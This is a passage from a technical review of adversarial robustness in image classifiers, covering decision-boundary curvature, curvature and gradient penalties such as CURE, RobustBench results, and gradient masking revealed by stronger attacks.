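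Paiton and colleagues report that using ELU activations had little effect on accuracy, but they leave the boundaries of networks with ReLU and other non-smooth activations to future work. They trained each CIFAR-10 network only once, so the comparison does not show how much curvature varies between training runs. They did this because five runs on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, gave similar results. The appendix shows this similarity for distances and for the number of directions found, but not for curvature.

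The error in the printed graph formula is unlikely to explain these results. Even if the code had the same error and skipped the rotation of the axes that makes it harmless, the error could produce the whole difference between the two kinds of network only if it affected them very differently.

On MNIST, adversarial training again moved the boundary outward, but the adversarially trained network kept more curvature in its adversarial directions than the corresponding CIFAR-10 network. The MNIST boundary was also harder to study. For more than 95% of the digits, the search found fewer than 30 perpendicular perturbations, partly because most pixels in these images are already close to pure black or white.

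### Are robust boundaries more complex?

Other researchers have argued that a robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary than an ordinary one. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) compared three small ReLU networks with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the class of the closest training example. The nearest-neighbour boundary is at least half as far from each training example as the closest example of another class. This boundary was visibly more intricate than those of the networks, and the nearest-neighbour classifier was much more robust.

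In *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022) tested this idea on deep networks. They define a boundary's complexity as its number of linear segments and assess it indirectly, by looking for images that a network can classify in a certain way only if its boundary has more than one segment.

One test for curvature takes each CIFAR-10 training image and, for each of the nine other classes, finds the 3,072 nearest images from that class. It then finds the weighted average of these neighbours that is closest to the original image. If the boundary between the two classes were flat and all the neighbours lay on one side, every weighted average of them would lie on that side too. A network that classifies all the neighbours correctly but gives the average the original image's class must therefore have a boundary that bends or has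 a crease.

Kienitz and colleagues selected the 132 blends whose distance from their original images was less than 1.375, half the smallest distance between any two training images of different classes. They tested 13 published robust networks on these blends, along with copies of the same architectures that they had retrained in the ordinary way.

| Robust network from | Robust version keeps the original class | Ordinary version keeps the original class |
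|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | 79% | 62% |
| Ding and colleagues | 93% | 52% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 94% | 50% |
| Rice and colleagues | 92% | 54% |

Kienitz and colleagues conclude from these results, and similar ones for the other nine networks, that robust networks learn more complex boundaries. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The 132 blends come from 450,000 combinations of an image and another class, and most are blurred pictures with no recognisable object. A network with larger margins will often assign such a blend to the original class simply because it is close to the original image.

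The test also requires the network to classify the neighbours correctly. If it misclassifies even one neighbour that contributes to the blend, a flat boundary could produce the same result. Robust networks may misclassify neighbours more often, since they tend to be less accurate on unaltered images. The test can detect that a boundary isn't flat, but it doesn't show how many segments the boundary has. To generalise from a single boundary near 132 blends to the whole boundary, Kienitz and colleagues have to assume, as they acknowledge, that extra complexity near one image adds to the complexity of the whole.

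Ordinary networks don't have flat boundaries either. Fawzi and colleagues blended ImageNet photographs that a network had assigned to the same class. Blends of two photographs stayed in that class about 80% of the time, but blends of five or more usually did not.

A boundary can pass the blend test and still be only slightly curved. Suppose an image is at (0, 1) and its neighbours from another class are at (−5, 0) and (5, 0). Of all blends of the two neighbours, (0, 0) is the closest to the image. A straight boundary at a height of 0.5 separates the image from its neighbours, gives the blend the neighbours' class, and leaves the image a margin of 0.5. No straight boundary that classifies all three points correctly can give the image a margin greater than 1.

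A circle of radius 13 around (0, 12.5) does better. It passes through (0, −0.5), below the blend and above both neighbours, so it keeps the blend in the image's class and increases the image's margin to 1.5. Its curvature is only 1/13, or about 0.08. A ReLU network needs more linear segments to build this robust boundary than the straight one, but the boundary doesn't bend sharply anywhere.

The findings of Paiton and colleagues and of Kienitz and colleagues are compatible, because a boundary can curve gently near the data and still need many flat segments to follow its full course. Adversarial training could also replace small, sharp bends with wider ones that go around more of the neighbouring images. Neither study shows this, because neither measures both the curvature and the number of segments in the same network.

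The size of the perturbations used in training may matter too. Kienitz and colleagues calculate that robustness provably requires extra complexity on CIFAR-10 only for l2 perturbations of at least 0.578. Paiton and colleagues trained with perturbations of 0.5, which is below that threshold, so the result neither predicts nor rules out a more complex boundary for their networks. A perturbation at the common l∞ limit of 8/255 can have an l2 length of up to 1.74, well above the threshold.

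Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training usually increased the variety of classes on the other side of the boundary near an image. It did so for eight of the ten original classes in the ResNet-50 and six in the WideResNet. This change might add segments to the boundary without adding curvature, because each additional class brings its own section of boundary, and flat sections can meet at corners.

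Studies that count linear pieces suggest the opposite of what Kienitz and colleagues found. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed an algorithm that finds every point along a line where a ReLU network switches from one linear formula to another. The algorithm follows the line through the network layer by layer and splits it wherever a neuron switches on or off. They found significantly fewer pieces near test images in networks trained with DiffAI, a method that limits how much the output can change over a whole region around each training image. These pieces belong to the network's function rather than its boundary, and a network can have many pieces on either side of a nearly straight boundary.

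*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) discusses earlier experiments in which the number of linear regions near the data fell late in training while robustness rose. The networks became flat around the training examples, and the borders between linear regions gathered near the decision boundary. The function can therefore become simpler around the training examples without the decision boundary becoming simpler.

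To determine how complex a boundary is overall, researchers would have to look beyond the boundary points closest to images. Burfitt and colleagues, for example, draw random points in a chosen region of the input space and measure the share that an attack can push across the boundary within a small distance. This share is roughly proportional to the boundary's total area in that region. Area differs from curvature, since a stack of parallel flat sheets has a large area but no curvature. Their experiments vary dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, but do not compare ordinary with adversarial training.

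### Vision transformers and other large models

No one appears to have published the principal curvatures of a vision transformer's decision boundary, with or without adversarial training. The closest measurements are of the loss. In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared Swin transformers on 3,200 ImageNet images.

| Average over images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
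| l2 norm of the loss gradient | 28.7 | 0.31 |
| Largest absolute eigenvalue of the loss Hessian | about 1,000,000 | 0.75 |
| Normalised curvature of the loss | about 10,000 | 2.17 |

The direction of the change matches the results for smaller convolutional networks, but the averages for the ordinary network are unreliable. The standard deviations of its Hessian norm and normalised curvature were about ten times the averages, so a few images could account for most of the totals. Normalised curvature of the loss depends partly on the steepness of F, so the fall in it does not measure straightening alone.

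These values describe the loss at the original images, but even a robust network's loss gradient changes on the way to the boundary. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues gradually moved 1,000 images towards their attacked versions, the loss gradient of the adversarially trained Swin grew considerably.

An older comparison suggested that transformers might be smoother than convolutional networks even without adversarial training. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) attacked 100 ImageNet images that a vision transformer and a large convolutional network had both classified correctly. The transformer's loss rose much more slowly as the attack proceeded. The paper did not measure curvature, and the slower rise could come from a smaller gradient or lower confidence.

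In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly large models without adversarial training depart from their linear approximations. They tested seven image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of features, on 1,000 ImageNet images. These included vision transformers such as CLIP and DINOv2. They compared the actual change in the features with the change that the Jacobian predicts, and recorded the smallest perturbation at which the two differed by more than 10% in size or direction.

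Along random directions, the median distance at which the linear approximation failed was between 0.05 and 0.31 grey levels, depending on the encoder, where one grey level is one step on the 0 to 255 scale. Along the Jacobian's most sensitive direction, it failed below 0.1 levels for at least 90% of images in every encoder. ImageNet attacks commonly use a limit of about four levels, so a gradient computed at the original image describes only a small part of the path. However, the encoders' features can bend this much without the decision boundary bending, because the boundary also depends on how a classifier combines them.

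Two other papers from 2026 use "curvature" to mean something else when they report it for large or robust models. *The Geometry of Robustness* measures how the loss of three CLIP transformers curves when their weights change, and finds large differences between layers. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* measures how sharply the path of a network's internal representations turns over a sequence of images. In a ResNet-50, adversarial training made these paths straighter than the input sequence itself, but training for resistance to shifts in position did not.

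Measuring the boundary of a large transformer would be practical. Many transformers use GELU, which has the second derivatives that the curvature formula needs. Computing all the principal curvatures for an ImageNet image would take too much computation, but the curvature within ten adversarial directions takes only one gradient and ten Hessian-vector products per boundary point.

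## Whether low curvature and small gradients cause robustness

Adversarial training flattens a network's decision boundary, makes its loss more linear, shrinks its gradients, and moves the boundary farther from the images. Measurements taken after training can't show whether the flattening caused this greater distance or merely accompanied it. To address this question, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived a formula that relates curvature to the smallest perturbation that causes an error. They also trained networks to have low curvature without training them to classify perturbed images.

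### A bound from a quadratic loss

The formula applies to a two-class network and a correctly classified image x. The network errs once the loss ℓ reaches log 2, or about 0.69, which is the loss when the correct class has a probability of 50%. The slack, c = log 2 − ℓ(x), is the amount by which an attacker has to raise the loss. Let g be the length of the loss gradient at x, H the input Hessian of the loss, and ν the largest eigenvalue of H, which the derivation assumes is not negative. If the loss is exactly quadratic around x, a perturbation r succeeds when

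∇ℓ(x)·r + ½rᵀHr ≥ c.

For a perturbation of length α, the first term is at most gα and the second is at most ½να². Success therefore requires gα + ½να² ≥ c, and solving for α gives

α ≥ (g/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1).

As ν approaches zero, the right-hand side approaches c/g, the first-order estimate of the margin. With c = g = 1, the bound falls as the curvature rises:

| Largest eigenvalue ν | Smallest harmful perturbation is at least |
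|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0.33 |
| 24 | 0.25 |

A slack of 1 can't occur with a threshold of log 2, but the bound depends only on the ratios between c, g and ν. Halving the loss, for example, halves all three and leaves the bound unchanged.

An attacker can always move the input along u, the eigenvector with eigenvalue ν, and this gives an upper bound on the smallest harmful perturbation. The upper bound has the same formula as the lower bound, with |∇ℓ(x)·u| in place of g, and the two are equal when the gradient is parallel to u. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average cosine between the gradient and u of 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards. With c = g = 1 and ν = 12, the smallest harmful perturbation lies between 0.33 and 0.37 for a cosine of 0.43, and between 0.33 and 0.34 for a cosine of 0.90.

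Writing d for the first-order estimate c/g and C for ν/g, which is the normalised curvature if ν is also the largest eigenvalue in absolute value, turns the lower bound into

(√(1 + 2Cd) − 1)/C.

Curvature has little effect on the bound when Cd is well below 1. When Cd is much larger than 1, the bound is close to √(2c/ν), and the gradient at the image has little effect. For example, with c = 1 and ν = 24, shrinking the gradient from 1 to 0 raises the bound only from 0.25 to 0.29, while removing the curvature instead raises it to 1. A training method that reduced the gradient at the images but not the curvature would gain little in this case.

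As Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out, lower curvature means greater robustness when the slack c and the gradient g are held fixed. Training changes all three. A network with no curvature, a slack of 1 and a gradient of 10 has a bound of 0.1, which is worse than the 0.25 of the most curved network in the table.

The formula also describes the quadratic approximation, which can differ a good deal from the network itself. Take a linear classifier whose F has a slope of 1. At an image with F = 1, the formula gives 1.03, which is close to the true margin of 1. At an image with F = 5, the true margin is 5, but the formula's supposed lower bound is 13.4. The error is larger at the second image because the classifier is more confident there, so the loss is nearly flat and steepens toward the boundary faster than the quadratic approximation does.

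The same derivation works better for F than for the loss. The slack is then F(x), g is the length of ∇F, and ν is the largest eigenvalue of minus the Hessian of F. For the linear classifier this gives exactly 5. For a ReLU network, the Hessian of F is zero at almost every image, so the derivation gives only the first-order estimate unless a finite step replaces the exact derivative.

With more than two classes, a loss below log 2 still guarantees a correct answer, since the correct class then has more than half of the probability. The lower bound for a quadratic loss therefore still holds, but the upper bound does not, because a network with ten classes can be right at any loss up to log 10.

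### Random noise and nearly flat boundaries

In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues proved a theorem about the curvature of the decision boundary. It relates the input margin to the amount of random noise a classifier can withstand.

The shortest path to a flat boundary runs along the normal. A path in another direction is longer by a factor of 1/|cos θ|, where θ is the angle between that direction and the normal. In n dimensions, |cos θ| is typically about 1/√n for a random direction, so random noise has to be about √n times as long as the worst-case perturbation to reach the boundary. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, which makes this factor about 55. If the attacker can choose the best perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor falls to about √(n/m).

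The theorem extends this result to boundaries that bend slightly. Let ρ be the margin at an image and κ the inscribed-ball curvature of the boundary between two classes. If every class whose boundary is close enough to matter satisfies

κ × (distance to that class's boundary) ≤ 0.2m/(ζ₂n),

then, with high probability, the smallest harmful perturbation in the subspace has a length between

0.875√ζ₁ · √(n/m) · ρ and 1.45√ζ₂ · √(n/m) · ρ.

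The numbers ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and on the permitted probability of failure. They are close to 1 when m is large. For the failure probability that Fawzi and colleagues plot, both lie between 0.8 and 1.3 when m is at least 250.

The curvature condition is strict when m is small. At that setting, for a 307-dimensional subspace in CIFAR-10, the inscribed balls must have a radius at least 62 times the distance to the boundary. For a single random direction, ζ₂ is about 1,090 and the required radius is more than 16 million times that distance. The theorem therefore provides very little information about pure random noise unless the boundary is almost exactly flat.

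Real networks still follow the √(n/m) rule closely. Fawzi and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 images each, using random subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the input's dimensions. They divided the smallest perturbation in the subspace that changed the network's prediction by √(n/m) times the margin, which should give 1 for a flat boundary. The averages ranged from 1.00 to 1.10. They took this as a sign that the boundaries have little curvature, and supported this with two-dimensional slices of them.

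A flat boundary is not necessarily robust against an attacker. The theorem takes the margin as given and compares it with the distance to the boundary in random directions. If a CIFAR-10 image has a margin of 0.01 and the boundary is flat, random noise must have a length of about 0.55 to cross it, but an attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation of only about 0.1. Fawzi and colleagues likewise conclude that a classifier highly vulnerable to worst-case perturbations is also vulnerable to noise that is mostly random and only mildly adversarial.

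### Flat but fragile, curved but safe

Two simple classifiers show that curvature doesn't determine the margin. The boundary of a linear classifier has zero curvature everywhere, yet an image can lie 0.001 away from it. If a class instead occupies a ball of radius 5 and the image is at its centre, every principal curvature of the boundary is 0.2, but no perturbation shorter than 5 can change the predicted class.

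Multiplying curvature by margin removes the units but doesn't help. The product is 0 for the fragile image and 1 for the safe one, and 1 is the highest value a positive principal curvature can produce at the nearest boundary point.

The quadratic formula, applied to F, gives the correct bound in both cases because it also includes the score and the gradient. For the ball, let F(x) = 25 − ‖x‖². At the centre, F is 25, the gradient is zero and the second derivative is −2 in every direction, so the bound is √(2 × 25/2) = 5. For the linear classifier, the bound is F divided by the gradient's length, or 0.001.

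Low curvature is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a large margin. It could still be a useful training target if networks trained to have lower curvature also end up with decision boundaries farther from the images. Testing this requires an experiment that changes the curvature.

### CURE, a penalty on curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their experiment curvature regularization, or CURE. They started from networks that had finished ordinary training and trained them for another 20 passes through the data. For each image x, the method works as follows:

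1. Compute the gradient of the loss at x.
2. Replace each entry of the gradient with its sign and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction z.
3. Move a distance h along z and compute the gradient there.
4. Add γ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖² to the loss, where γ sets the strength of the penalty, and adjust the weights to lower the total.

The difference between the two gradients is approximately hHz, so the penalty is large when the loss bends strongly along z. The loss bends sharply in only a few directions, so penalising random ones would be inefficient. The gradient tends to point along one of the sharply bending directions, and taking its signs matches the direction to an l∞ attack. Using the gradient without taking signs gave almost identical results. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues raised h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five passes, and set γ to 4 for a ResNet-18 and 8 for a WideResNet.

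The next table gives accuracy on unaltered images, then accuracy under PGD. The attack used 20 steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 10 steps and a limit of 12/255 on SVHN.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | SVHN, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% / 0.0% | 94.6% / 0.0% | 96.3% / 0.9% |
| CURE | 81.2% / 36.3% | 83.1% / 41.4% | 91.1% / 28.4% |
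| Adversarial | 79.4% / 43.7% | 87.3% / 45.8% | 93% / 33% |

CURE reached 83% of adversarial training's robust accuracy on the ResNet-18, 90% on the WideResNet and 86% on SVHN. The paper's abstract calls this robustness "on par with adversarial training", which is too generous for a gap of 7.4 percentage points on the ResNet-18. Its discussion of the results calls it slightly worse. The adversarial training results come from other papers, so the training runs aren't matched. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the shortfall comes either from higher-order derivatives, which the penalty ignores, or from a poor choice of γ and h.

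Even so, one network's robust accuracy rose from 0% to 36% without its being trained to classify attacked images, which is strong evidence that something in the penalty causes robustness. More thorough attacks reduced accuracy only slightly, to 41.1% on the WideResNet with 100 PGD steps. During fine-tuning, the estimated curvature fell as the robust accuracy rose.

It is less clear that lower curvature caused the robustness. The penalty compares two gradients without dividing by their size, so a network can also lower it by making its loss less steep. A test of curvature alone would have to reduce the curvature while keeping the gradients as large as before.

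### Separating curvature from steepness

Srinivas and colleagues came close to such a test in 2022. They built networks whose layers limit the normalised curvature everywhere, not only at the training images, but still allow large gradients.

Their main tool is a shifted version of softplus, log((1 + e^(βx))/2)/β. The shift makes the output zero when the input is zero, so that errors there don't build up from layer to layer. The function approaches ReLU for large β and the straight line x/2 as β goes to zero. The network learns a separate β for each layer, and training penalises the sum of these values. The convolutional and fully connected layers have a spectral norm of 1. Another penalty restrains the batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network.

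Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR-10. The table gives the loss's gradient norm and normalised curvature, both averaged over test images, and accuracy under a PGD attack with an l2 limit of 0.2.

| Training | Gradient norm | Normalised curvature | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 16.1% |
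| Softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 70 | 77.4% | 16.2% |
| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 70 | 77.2% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 38.1% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% | 39.0% |
| Low-curvature network with gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 42.7% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 45.0% |

Cutting the normalised curvature to about a quarter of its original value, with gradients still large, added at most 1.6 points of robust accuracy. Cutting the gradient norm by more than half added 22 points. Once the gradients were small, limiting the curvature added another 4.6 points.

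In this experiment, CURE reduced the gradient norm exactly as much as the gradient penalty did, and the two methods gave almost the same robust accuracy. The smaller gradients could therefore explain most of CURE's benefit.

Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about curvature. First, the "ordinary" network used softplus with β = 1,000 to imitate ReLU, so each kink produced a tall spike of curvature about a thousandth of a unit wide. Lowering β spreads out these spikes, which can greatly reduce the measured curvature without changing how the loss behaves over the length of an attack. The gain from low curvature may therefore have been small because the measure picked up bending on too fine a scale. Second, the gradient penalty also cut normalised curvature by two thirds, so its 22-point gain can't be attributed to reduced steepness alone.

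Srinivas and colleagues say that low curvature is necessary for robustness, but their proof shows something else. They prove that a perturbation of length r changes the loss by at most

r‖∇ℓ‖(1 + rCe^(rC)),

where C is the highest normalised curvature nearby. An upper limit of this kind shows that small gradients and low curvature are sufficient together. It doesn't show that every robust network must have them, and the image at the centre of the ball is a counterexample. The limit is also very loose. With C = 25 and r = 0.2, it allows about 740 times the change that the gradient alone predicts.

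An appendix to the preprint *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) repeats the comparison using the version of PGD in AutoAttack that aims for specific wrong classes.

| Training | Unaltered images | Under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7% | 22.1% |
| Low-curvature network | 76.6% | 23.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.4% | 50.3% |
| Low-curvature network with gradient penalty | 76.6% | 52.5% |
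| Adversarial training | 75.5% | 55.2% |
| All three combined | 75.4% | 59.2% |
| CURE with gradient penalty | 74.2% | 60.8% |

Adversarial training still beats each smoothness method used alone, and the low-curvature network is still barely ahead of the ordinary one. CURE alone reached 50.1%, which is now just below the gradient penalty instead of just above it. Adding a curvature limit to the gradient penalty now gains only 2.2 points. Adding both smoothness methods to adversarial training gained 4 points with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, so adversarial training alone does not provide all of their benefit.

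In the last row, smoothness penalties did better than a mild form of adversarial training, which used three PGD steps and an l2 limit of 0.1. That limit is half the largest perturbation in the earlier test and a fifth of the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Training on perturbations as large as those in the test might have closed the gap.

The experiment also found CURE no faster than three-step adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had presented CURE as the more efficient method because its penalty needs two backward passes, against about ten for a strong attack. On the hardware that Srinivas and colleagues used, one pass through the data took about 500 seconds with either CURE or three-step adversarial training, 350 with the low-curvature network and gradient penalty, 270 with the gradient penalty alone, and 100 with ordinary training.

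### Gradient penalties on ImageNet

If small gradients do most of the work, a gradient penalty should also succeed on larger problems. For years it did not, and many researchers considered it much inferior to adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues revisited it in 2024 with Swin transformers on ImageNet. They minimised

0.8ℓ(x) + 1.2(ε/σ)‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁,

where ε is 4/255 and σ = 0.225 converts it to the scale of the network's inputs.

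This penalty is closely related to adversarial training, which minimises the loss after the attack. To first order, that loss is the original loss plus ε times the l1 norm of its gradient. Training with the penalty minimises the same two terms without computing a perturbed image, but gives the gradient term 1.5 times as much weight relative to the loss.

| Training of Swin-B | Unaltered images | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
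|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial, 3 PGD steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The gradient penalty reached 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy at the largest limit and took 63% as long per batch. The gap between the methods grew from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 points at 4/255. A first-order approximation should become less accurate with distance, which could explain the growing gap, but the adversarially trained network also had the advantage of training at 4/255. Strengthening the penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 1.5 points.

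Part of the remaining gap may come from misclassified images. These mostly had large gradients in the adversarially trained network, but many had small ones in a network trained with the penalty. A small gradient can't add to robust accuracy if the network already gets the image wrong, so the penalty may use some of the network's flexibility on images where it has no benefit.

To find out why earlier attempts had failed, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLU functions in a normally trained ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU, which are both smooth activations. This reduced its accuracy to zero, so they briefly retrained the two new versions, gave the ReLU version the same extra training, and then applied both robust training methods to all three.

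| Activation | Gradient penalty: unaltered / AutoAttack | Adversarial training: unaltered / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% / 6.82% | 59.46% / 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% / 30.00% | 59.34% / 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% / 30.58% | 60.58% / 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU added 23 points of robust accuracy under the gradient penalty but only one point under adversarial training. A single neuron, ReLU(wx + b), shows why the penalty works less well with ReLU. Its slope is w when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Changing b enough to switch the neuron off would remove the slope, but a very small change in b has no effect on it. Gradient descent relies on the effects of very small changes, so the penalty does not lead it to adjust b. With GELU, the slope varies gradually with b, so gradient descent can reduce the slope by adjusting b.

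Besides a smooth activation, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues needed an optimiser that adapts its step sizes and a low learning rate at the start of training. Without these, accuracy collapsed even in smooth networks. The earlier failures were therefore at least partly failures of optimisation, which makes them weak evidence against the idea that small gradients cause robustness. Srinivas and colleagues got a large benefit from a gradient penalty in a network that approximated ReLU, but they used a weaker penalty and much smaller perturbations. ReLU's kinks seem to matter most when the penalty has to be strong.

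Another experiment in the 2024 paper produced robustness without penalising the size of any derivative. The gradients of robust networks tend to be largest along the edges of objects, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B to align the gradient of a likely class's logit with the edges in the image. This network reached 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 60% of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy. The training may have made the network less steep as a side effect. If it did not, robustness depends on which pixels a network responds to as well as how strongly it responds.

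### Newer methods and the current leaders

Some recent work tries to make networks smoother indirectly. In *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection*, Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2025) show that a network whose internal features stay stable under Gaussian noise also has smaller eigenvalues in the input Hessian of its loss. They also prove a converse, that lower curvature makes the features more stable under such noise.

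If the loss is quadratic, adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to an image raises its average loss by ½σ² times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The gradient term averages to zero because the noise is as likely to point up the slope as down it. Training on noisy images therefore penalises the sum of the eigenvalues without the need to compute the Hessian. Nguyen and colleagues found that their networks were also more robust to blocked-out patches and reduced resolution. However, the √n factor for flat boundaries shows that resistance to random damage of this kind doesn't imply resistance to an attacker.

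*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) replaces the attack in adversarial training with a penalty on a few input directions, which the method recomputes at each step. For inputs of 784 values, removing seven such directions from the perturbations eliminated about two thirds of their adversarial effect, while removing seven random directions eliminated almost none. Training took about as much computation as adversarial training with 2.8 PGD steps. Multi-step adversarial training was still substantially better against large perturbations.

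No leading method on RobustBench, the public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, relies on smoothness penalties alone. In July 2026, Bunzel catalogued the leaderboard's 186 robust networks, the newest from 2024, and described them all as adversarially trained. MeanSparse, which Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) apply to networks that have already been adversarially trained, led all four rankings.

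| Ranking | Limit | Robust accuracy before MeanSparse | With MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | l∞, 8/255 | 42.67% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | l∞, 4/255 | 59.56% | 62.12% |

MeanSparse makes a network less smooth in the mathematical sense. Just before each activation function, it replaces a value with its average over the training images if the two differ by less than a threshold, and otherwise leaves the value unchanged. Small variations around the average then have no effect, but a value that crosses the threshold jumps, and a function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant. The most robust networks on the leaderboard are thus insensitive to many small changes without being smooth everywhere. An attacker's success depends on how far the scores move within the permitted distance, not on whether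 they move gradually.

The best results from smoothness penalties fall well short of these records. On CIFAR-10, CURE reached 41.4%, compared with the record of 75.28%, even though CURE was tested against a weaker attack. On ImageNet, the gradient penalty reached 51.58%, which is above the 46.7% average of the 30 robust networks that Bunzel lists but more than ten points below the leader. Some of that gap exists because the leader is a larger transformer.

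Much of the improvement in the best results has come from larger-scale adversarial training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robust accuracy depends on network size, the amount of data and the quality of synthetic training images. Their best network reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and their projections level off at about 90%. They estimate that human accuracy would level off there too, because some permitted perturbations change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. A classifier that kept the same answer under every permitted perturbation of those images would be too smooth.

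## When a model looks smooth but is not robust

Adversarial training and gradient penalties shrink a network's loss gradients, but so does overconfidence. If the loss is close to zero all around an image, the loss's gradient and Hessian are too, even if the decision boundary is nearby.

A classifier with a single input x shows how this happens. Let F(x) = kx, and let the correct answer at x = 1 be the class with positive F. The boundary is at x = 0 for every positive k, so the margin is always 1. The loss is log(1 + e^(−kx)), and its gradient with respect to x has size k/(1 + e^(kx)).

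| Scale k | Loss gradient at x = 1 | Second derivative of the loss at x = 1 | Loss gradient at the boundary | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.0045 | 5 | 1 |
| 200 | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁸³ | 100 | 1 |

With k = 200, the loss stays below 0.01 until x falls to about 0.023, then climbs steeply. Someone who measured only at x = 1 would call this the smoothest of the three classifiers.

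A small gradient alone doesn't stop an attack. The l∞ form of PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it works as well with k = 10 as with k = 1. But the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so with k = 200 the software returns a gradient of exactly zero. In this simplest form of gradient masking, an attack that starts at x = 1 never moves because zero has no sign.

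Croce and Hein found the same effect in a published CIFAR-10 network. When they ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images, almost every entry of the loss gradient was zero, so the attack achieved little. After they divided all the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the network's predictions, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

### Tiny gradients on ImageNet

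Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues split 10,000 ImageNet images by whether a ten-step PGD attack succeeded, and averaged the l1 norm of the loss gradient in each group.

| Network | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Mean gradient where PGD failed | Mean gradient where PGD succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.25% | 0% | 0.030 | 3,021 |
| Swin-B, ordinary training | 2.77% | 0% | 546 | 3,983 |
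| Swin-L, ordinary training | 2.07% | 0% | 286 | 2,453 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 39.98% | 34.96% | 11.8 | 86.8 |

PGD failed against the ordinary ResNet-50 on only about 25 images, and AutoAttack then succeeded on all of them. Yet the mean gradient on those images was almost 400 times smaller than on the images where PGD failed against the adversarially trained ResNet-50. The adversarially trained model also classified most of the latter images correctly under AutoAttack.

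High confidence could explain this. Suppose the gradient of the logit difference F at the 25 images had an l1 norm of 3,000, about the same as the loss gradients elsewhere. A loss gradient of 0.03 would then require a wrong-class probability of about 0.00001, or F ≈ 11.5. The first-order margin would be 11.5/3,000, or about 0.004, which is well within the attack's limit of 4/255 (about 0.016).

The result fits masking but doesn't prove it. AutoAttack's success shows that adversarial images existed nearby, but not why PGD missed them. A norm of 0.030 spread over 150,528 pixel values is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per value, which 32-bit arithmetic can easily represent, so PGD may have needed more than ten steps. The ordinary Swin networks also had large gradients on the images where PGD failed, so vanishing gradients are unlikely to be the main reason it missed those. Measuring the gradients of the logit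 differences at the same images would help explain why PGD failed.

### How defences fell to stronger tests

Besides confidence, a defence's design can also mask gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year and found that seven relied on such masking. Some contained steps with no derivative, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Attacks that replaced the useless gradients with workable estimates defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. Adversarial training with PGD, one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

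Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks do better than multi-step ones.
- Attacks without access to the network's gradients do better than attacks with it.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation still fail on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial images that gradient attacks miss.
- Raising the limit doesn't raise the success rate.

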